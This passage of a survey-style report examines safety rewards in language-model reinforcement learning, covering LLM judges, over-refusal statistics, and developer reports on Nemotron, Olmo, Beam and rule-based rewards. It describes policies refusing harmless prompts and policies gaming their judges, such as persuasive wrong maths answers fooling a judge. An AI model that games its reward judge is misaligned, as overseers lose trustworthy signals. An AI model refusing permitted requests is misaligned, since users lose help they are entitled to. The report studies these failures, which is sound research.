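| | Jev's probability | 4.0 / 15.3 | 25.6 / 15.7 | 22.7 / 34.1 |
| | With helpfulness | 1.7 / 3.3 | 42.8 / 22.9 | 59.4 / 53.2 |
| | Second judge if Jev is uncertain | 2.3 / 9.7 | 49.7 / 39.3 | 17.0 / 26.2 |
| | Second judge always | 6.0 / 7.7 | 29.7 / 31.5 | 25.3 / 33.1 |
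| Qwen2.5, 7B | None (starting model) | 24.0 | 17.9 | – |
| | Jev's probability | 5.3 / 4.7 | 47.8 / 76.9 | 16.8 / 19.7 |
| | With helpfulness | 2.7 / 11.7 | 70.2 / 26.6 | 44.1 / 46.5 |
| | Second judge if Jev is uncertain | 6.0 / 23.7 | 74.3 / 17.7 | 13.3 / 20.0 |
| | Second judge always | 17.0 / 19.7 | 19.2 / 15.5 | 17.8 / 25.6 |

The helpfulness rating had a large and consistent effect. With it, both Llama policies beat the starting model on AlpacaEval, and both Qwen policies recovered most of what they had lost. Their answers were still shorter than the starting models', so length does not explain the higher scores. Safety fell only in the second Qwen run. These results support adding a helpfulness score to the reward even when some of the prompts are harmless. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because Lee and colleagues did not check gpt-oss's AlpacaEval verdicts against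 human ones.

Over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard remained unpredictable. Qwen refused 70.2% of these prompts in one run with the helpfulness rating and 26.6% in the other, both above its starting rate. Training included harmless prompts from the wider OR-Bench collection and penalised refusing them, but this did not reliably prevent refusals of the hardest ones. Lee and colleagues list over-refusal on borderline prompts as an open problem.

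Two runs of the same method can differ this much, so a single run with each reward cannot show which one causes less over-refusal. Safety can also vary as much within a run. In the second Llama run with gpt-4o-mini judging every answer, HarmBench attacks succeeded 73.0% of the time after 100 steps, 1.7% after 200 and 7.7% after 300.

### Calling a stronger judge

Many developers would expect to fix a cheap judge's errors by passing its uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried this with a reward model in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* and found that it worked better than sending the stronger judge the same number of randomly chosen cases.

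Having gpt-4o-mini take over Jev's uncertain cases brought little benefit in the safety experiments. HarmBench results for Llama were not clearly different, but refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 25.6% to 49.7% and from 15.7% to 39.3%. In one Qwen run, HarmBench attacks succeeded almost as often as against the starting model.

The second judge, gpt-4o-mini, is partly responsible for the over-refusal. Human annotators labelled 40 of the answers on which Jev was uncertain. gpt-4o-mini caught seven of the nine harmful ones but also flagged 58.1% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, caught eight and flagged 25.8% of the harmless ones. A better judge might therefore cause less over-refusal, but it would also cost more. Jev's verdicts for a whole training run cost about $2, and general-purpose judges can cost tens or hundreds of times as much.

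A better second judge for uncertain cases still wouldn't catch Jev's confident misses, because Jev sends it only the uncertain ones. Having the second judge review everything might not help much either, since gpt-4o-mini gave the same verdict as Jev at least 97.4% of the time on answers that Jev confidently passed or flagged.

### What human annotators found

The results so far on confident misses rest on the verdicts of Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss. To check them, two annotators labelled 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. The sample deliberately included many disputed answers.

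| Verdicts | Answers | Harmful by the final label | Harmful according to either annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev and Qwen3Guard both pass | 98 | 0.1% (adjusted) | – |
| Jev passes confidently, Qwen3Guard flags | 60 | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Jev is uncertain | 40 | 22.5% | 30.0% |

Jev confidently flagged the remaining two answers in the sample. The adjustment in the first row reflects how common plain refusals were in the full set of answers.

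In the second row, "flags" includes Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label. Eight of the 60 answers (13.3%, with a 95% interval of 5.0% to 23.3%) were harmful by the final label. Qwen3Guard's counts of confident misses use its "unsafe" label, and two of the 18 answers with that label were harmful. Lee and colleagues conclude that the reference judges overstate confident misses seven- to ninefold. The ninefold figure is based on those two harmful answers, and the overstatement would fall to about threefold if an answer counted as harmful whenever either annotator said it was.

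The annotators often disagreed about which answers were harmful. Their kappa was only 0.21, although they gave the same label to about 85% of the answers that both could judge. Kappa was low partly because harmful answers were rare, so two annotators who mostly answered "harmless" would often agree by chance. The same annotator's label was used for every disagreement, and no confident miss was labeled harmful by both annotators.

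Jev confidently passed ten answers whose final label was harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared blind spot. But the annotators disagreed on all ten, so the stronger judges may have used the same threshold for harm as one of the annotators.

The audit also cannot show how the rate of confident misses changed during training, because it covered only the end. If Qwen3Guard overstated confident misses by the same factor throughout, the increase of 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points under yes-or-no rewards would shrink to about 0.2 points. If its errors grew as the policy changed, there may have been no increase. To settle this, annotators would need to label early and late answers from those runs and from the WildGuard runs.

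### The same problem where answers can be checked

Each mathematics problem has a known answer, which avoids the dispute over labels. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on school word problems. A language model judged whether each solution was correct without seeing the answer, and the reward was the judge's rescaled probability of "yes". Wang could therefore count how many wrong solutions each judge accepted.

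Every judge was fooled more often as training went on. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, while the judge came to accept all of its solutions. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the policy's accuracy stayed at 33%, but the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted rose from 16% to 47%. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, judges that were better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones before training were fooled less (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

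Chance mattered here too. By step 119 in one of four runs with the 7-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy had fooled the judge on half of the wrong solutions that the judge would originally have rejected. The policy never reached half in the other three runs, although one lasted at least 250 steps.

Wang's rewards were probabilities, like Jev's, so a finer signal does not prevent reward hacking by itself. The two tasks differ in how easily a policy can get a high reward without exploiting the judge's errors. A weak model can't become good at mathematics in a few hundred steps, so persuasive wrong solutions are its easiest way to a higher reward. A policy can always refuse a harmful prompt, which is safe and earns nearly full reward. This easy option may be why confident misses became rarer in the Jev runs, and it helps explain why these policies so often refused too much.

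## What developers of open models report about their safety rewards

Most of the policies discussed so far had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and researchers trained them mainly to study safety. A company that releases a full-scale model also has to teach it programming, mathematics, tool use and conversation, so safety is only a small part of the training. The technical reports for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and Reflection's Beam describe the safety part in some detail, and neither names an open safety classifier as the source of the safety reward. Nvidia used a classifier to filter fine-tuning data, while Reflection had a language model judge each answer in context.

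### Nemotron 3: a classifier for filtering, a general judge for the reward

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model with 31.6 billion parameters. For its safety fine-tuning, Nvidia collected harmful prompts and jailbreaks from four public datasets and balanced them with safe prompts. It wrapped the harmful prompts in instructions that encouraged suitable refusals, such as suggesting a helpline in response to prompts about self-harm. A "content-safety classifier" then filtered the answers. Nvidia does not name the classifier or say how many answers it removed.

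Most of the reinforcement learning used tasks that software or a language model can check, such as mathematics and programming problems, and none of the listed tasks concerns safety. Only a separate stage could have rewarded safety, using a *generative reward model*, a language model that reasons in writing before it scores an answer. Nvidia built this reward model by training a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on human preferences and synthetic safety examples.

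The judge reads two answers to the same prompt, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair. Nvidia arranged 16 answers in a ring and compared each with the next, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. The basic reward for an answer is the average of its scores from two comparisons.

This reward has no separate harmlessness term. A harmful answer loses points only if the judge has learned to score it low, and the developer has no weight to adjust if the policy turns out too harmful or too cautious. Nvidia also rewarded brevity. Within each group, the shortest answer gains 0.5 points over the longest, and the shortest reasoning gains another 0.5. A short refusal with little reasoning could gain a full point over a long, careful answer. The main table of results contains no safety or over-refusal test, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

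Later Nemotron models kept the general approach. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists learning from human feedback as the last of three reinforcement learning stages, and *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) reused the generative reward model from Nemotron 3 Ultra.

### Olmo 3: safety from stage to stage

The order of the stages matters because later training can undo earlier safety gains. Ai2, which developed WildGuard, released Olmo 3 checkpoints from several points in training, so outsiders can measure these changes. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for five of the checkpoints. Instruct is the ordinary chat model and Think is the reasoning model.

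| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |

Direct preference optimisation, which came after supervised fine-tuning, raised the unsafe rate in both models. Reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench, but the final Instruct model still gave unsafe answers to AILuminate prompts about twice as often as it had after supervised fine-tuning. These rates don't show whether the safer checkpoint also refused more harmless requests.

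Think may be less safe than Instruct for reasons other than its reasoning training, because the two models also had different data and objectives. Different data filters are a less likely explanation, since *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Ai2 built its filters mainly for Think but also used them on Instruct's data.

### Beam: a judge that knows the request

Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of which are active for any one token. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that Reflection trained two models from the same checkpoint: an agentic teacher for programming, reasoning and similar tasks, and an alignment teacher for safety, accuracy and helpfulness. Reflection then combined them through distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns to match the teachers' token probabilities.

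Safety examples made up 1.6% of the alignment teacher's fine-tuning examples. To create them, Reflection gave a model its safety policy and a request, and the model wrote several answers with reasoning. A language model judge discarded answers that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model then rewrote the reasoning so that it didn't recite the policy, and Reflection removed the policy from the prompt before training. ThinkSafe similarly removed its instruction to refuse, but Reflection's policy covers when to answer as well as when to refuse.

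For reinforcement learning, Reflection used five harmful tasks for every harmless one. The tasks included single requests, longer conversations, jailbreaks and situations where an agent might act unsafely. Reflection dropped tasks that the fine-tuned model already handled reliably. Safety tasks made up a fixed 5% of the alignment teacher's reinforcement learning data.

The judge classifies how the policy responded, and the score depends on whether the request was harmful:

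| Request | Answers | Helps with a different, safe goal | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Harmful | Fail | Pass | Pass |

This reward treats refusals and safe alternatives to a harmful request equally, whereas Self-RedTeam favoured refusals and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL favoured useful alternatives.

The judge's input also includes information that a classifier would not normally have. For a jailbreak, it includes the plain request that the attack was meant to disguise, which helps when the prompt is encoded or hidden among harmless questions. For a conversation, it includes the earlier turns, and for an agent task, it also includes the specific action that would be unsafe. Reflection does not name the judge model, so readers cannot tell whether it is open.

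The judge's instructions specify what to look for, so its task is easier than a general harm classifier's. However, as in Self-RedTeam, a wrong label on the request would lead to rewarding the wrong behaviour.

### What each stage did to Beam

In repeated training runs, Reflection found that reinforcement learning made the alignment teacher refuse more harmful requests but answer fewer harmless ones, and that distillation partly reversed both changes. For the released model, refusals and safe alternatives on harmful requests rose by 8.3% during reinforcement learning, while compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%. During distillation, refusals and safe alternatives fell by 4.4%, and compliance rose by 9.9%.

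These are relative changes. If each is measured from the previous stage, the released model's scores imply roughly the following rates:

| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 86% | 83% |
| After reinforcement learning | 93% | 74% |
| After distillation | 88.9% | 81.5% |

By these estimates, distillation kept about two fifths of the safety gain and reversed more than four fifths of the loss in compliance. From fine-tuning to release, the refusal rate for harmful requests rose by only about 3 percentage points, so most of Beam's safety behaviour came from fine-tuning or earlier. The figures don't show how safe the model would have been if Reflection had skipped safety reinforcement learning, because distillation also mixed in the agentic teacher.

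The ratio of harmful to harmless tasks may explain the loss of compliance during reinforcement learning, because a policy that refused everything would pass five sixths of these tasks. In experiments with TARS, a higher share of harmful prompts made the policy safer but increased over-refusal. The partial reversal of this loss could mean that the student copied the alignment teacher imperfectly, or that the agentic teacher made it more likely to answer.

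Model size also made a large difference. In an early experiment, Reflection increased the alignment teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or method. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, while the pass rate on harmful requests dropped by 3.1%. If this result generalizes, small-model experiments may overstate how much over-refusal a safety reward causes in a large model. But this was a single comparison on a preliminary version of Reflection's own test.

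### Predicting which behaviour a reward will strengthen

Reflection also tried to predict the effects of a reward before training. Suppose a share p of the model's answers show some behaviour, and their average reward is g standard deviations above that of the other answers in the same group. GRPO should then change the log-odds of the behaviour at a rate of about

d/dt ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ 2k · g · p(1 − p)

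where k is a constant for the training setup. A positive g makes the behaviour more common, and a negative g makes it rarer. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when half of the answers show the behaviour but only 0.02 when 2% do, so a rare behaviour changes about 13 times more slowly at the same g. This is one reason to demonstrate a desired behaviour in fine-tuning before rewarding it.

Reflection estimated k from one completed run. A related equation then predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. Predictions based on the starting model's best result in several attempts had a correlation of only 0.46. Reflection used the method to reduce unwanted behaviours such as unnecessary formatting. A developer could also use it to check whether a safety reward is likely to increase refusals of harmless prompts,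 since measuring p and g takes only a few dozen groups of answers.

### How well Beam performed

Reflection tested the released model on 1,500 conversations written by people and spread evenly over 15 categories of harm. About half were adversarial. Annotators had sorted each request into one of four levels, and Beam's pass rate varied widely between them:

| Request | Passing behaviour | Pass rate |
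|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Answers | 87.7% |
| Borderline but harmless | Answers | 70.8% |
| Borderline but harmful | Refuses or redirects | 83.4% |
| Clearly harmful | Refuses or redirects | 94.7% |

Among requests related to categories of harm, Beam failed to answer about one in eight clearly harmless ones and nearly three in ten borderline ones. On 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, it refused only 2.3% and redirected 1.1%, rates similar to those of other open models.

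Beam had the highest overall rate of refusing or redirecting harmful requests among the open models tested. No other model did better on both harmful and harmless requests. But the test uses almost the same scoring rule as Beam's training reward, which gives Beam an advantage over models whose developers used different standards for acceptable responses. The test also counts any attempt to answer a harmful request as a failure, even if the answer leaves out the dangerous details.

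Reflection checked its evaluation judge against human labels, which many of the smaller studies did not do. Three annotators labelled each of 600 responses, and the judge matched the majority label on 91.5% of them. Krippendorff's alpha among the annotators was 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement) when refusals and safe alternatives counted as one category. Annotators in WildGuard's test agreed less about harm. It is probably easier to decide whether a response attempts a request than whether it is harmful.

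### Grading answers against written rules

Reflection's judge applies one simple rule, whereas an earlier method from OpenAI checks each answer against many. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes this method, which was meant to control how a model refuses as well as when. Human ratings had caused problems when the annotators' instructions were incomplete. In one experiment, some annotators rating answers to self-harm prompts preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline, which would not help users elsewhere.

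The method starts with a written policy that assigns each type of request one of three responses: a short refusal, a more sympathetic refusal for people in distress, or full compliance. OpenAI's researchers broke the policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model, the *grader*, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

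R(x, y) = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_Nφ_N(x, y)

where r is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is a probability based on the grader's estimates, and each w is a weight. The table applies invented weights of +3 for refusing, −2 for judgmental language and −4 for disallowed content to three answers to a harmful request.

| Answer | Helpfulness score | P(refuses) | P(judgmental) | P(disallowed) | Total reward |
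|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.67 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 1.47 |
| Harmful answer | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −1.75 |

The helpfulness score alone would rank the harmful answer first, but the rules reverse the order.

OpenAI did not choose the weights by hand. A language model wrote four answers of different quality to each training prompt, and the written policy determined their order. The weights were then fitted to minimise the average of

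max(0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer))

This loss is zero once the better answer scores at least one point higher. Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop. When Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand instead, the policy generally refused more harmless requests.

They compared three policies of roughly GPT-4's size. One was trained only for helpfulness, one also used human safety ratings, and one used the rules. The first two result columns in the table are based on human judgments, and F1 is their harmonic mean. The last column gives the share of answers that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe when the policies were given 790 unsafe WildChat prompts.

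| Training | Safe answers | Harmless requests answered | F1 | Safe according to Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 85.7% |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 98.8% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 95.2% |

In the headline comparison, the policy trained with rules scored 97.1 and the policy trained with human ratings scored 91.7. But the helpfulness-only policy, which had no safety training, scored 95.8, and the gap between it and the rule-trained policy is small enough to be due to chance. Llama Guard 2, which was not used in training, gives clearer evidence that the rules reduced harm. It flagged 14.3% of the helpfulness-only policy's answers and 4.8% of the rule-trained policy's. Training with human ratings reduced harm further but caused much more over-refusal.

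Human ratings did worse partly because of how OpenAI had collected them. The first policy trained on them refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. Only a third of the harmless training prompts included a refusal as an example of a bad answer, so the reward model had not learned that refusing harmless prompts was wrong. Mu and colleagues added such examples and trained the policy again. The experiment therefore doesn't show that human ratings inevitably cause over-refusal. A rule-based reward penalises each unnecessary refusal directly, so it avoids this gap in the data.

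### From detailed rules to judges that read a policy

Later systems use written policies in more than one place. Beam's fine-tuning follows Deliberative Alignment, a later OpenAI method that uses the written policy to produce training examples with reasoning. The model being trained can learn from these to reason about the rules, whereas rule-based rewards only score its answers. During reinforcement learning, Beam's judge needs only one label per answer instead of a long list of probabilities.

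Outside its safety reward, Reflection used detailed rules to grade office work such as reports and spreadsheets. Before training, it had language models, some of which could read the rules, try to earn credit without doing the work. During training, another judge checked for shortcuts and set the reward to zero when it found one. Reflection does not describe similar checks for the safety reward, although a policy could also exploit a safety judge's mistakes.

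Llama Guard can read a list of rules, and newer safety classifiers accept longer policies written for a particular application. Nvidia's 4-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator can apply a custom policy with or without written reasoning. Singh and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.85 on two tests of applying custom policies, compared with 0.83 for IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3. Turning on reasoning did not raise the average. They present the model as a filter for deployed chatbots, but a developer could also use it as a training reward.

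### A fixed classifier or a prompted judge

A fixed classifier, which applies the definition of harm it learned in training, usually takes less compute to run than a grader that applies rules. Open guard models are small and write only a short verdict. OpenAI's grader had to be far larger, and its rules multiply the compute needed because it has to assess more than a dozen statements for each answer. On the labelled answers used to develop its prompts, the largest grader judged these statements correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 74.8% for one trained with about 0.5% of the compute. Larger graders also led to less over-refusal. A judge like Beam's, which returns one label, needs less compute, and safety tasks were only a twentieth of Beam's training mix.

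Prompted judges are much easier to adapt to a new content policy than fixed classifiers. If a company decides to allow medical advice that it used to forbid, it can edit the judge's instructions the same day, while a fixed classifier may need new labels and retraining. But someone still has to check the new instructions. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 answers by hand to develop their grader's prompts and often needed several attempts to make a prompt accurate. With either method, the developer has to train the language model again before its behaviour changes.

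Fixed classifiers are more consistent than prompted judges, because a downloaded classifier with a fixed threshold will give essentially the same verdict next year. A prompted judge's verdict can change with the wording of its instructions, and if the judge runs on a company's servers, an update can change the verdict without warning. But a fixed classifier also repeats its mistakes, which gives the policy a stable target to exploit. A prompted judge can use context that a classifier lacks, such as the intent behind a jailbreak, though a general-purpose model is not automatically a good judge, as gpt-4o-mini's false alarms in the Jev experiments showed.

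Outside researchers can recalculate a reward most easily when it comes from a named open classifier, because they can download the same model. Rewards from some prompted judges are nearly as easy to reproduce. Nvidia released the generative reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano but did not name its filtering classifier. OpenAI published its grading prompts, code and synthetic data, but its grader was an internal model. Outsiders know Beam's scoring rule but not its judge, so they cannot reproduce the reward exactly. They can still test the released model with other judges, as the Qwen Team did for Qwen3-4B-SafeRL.
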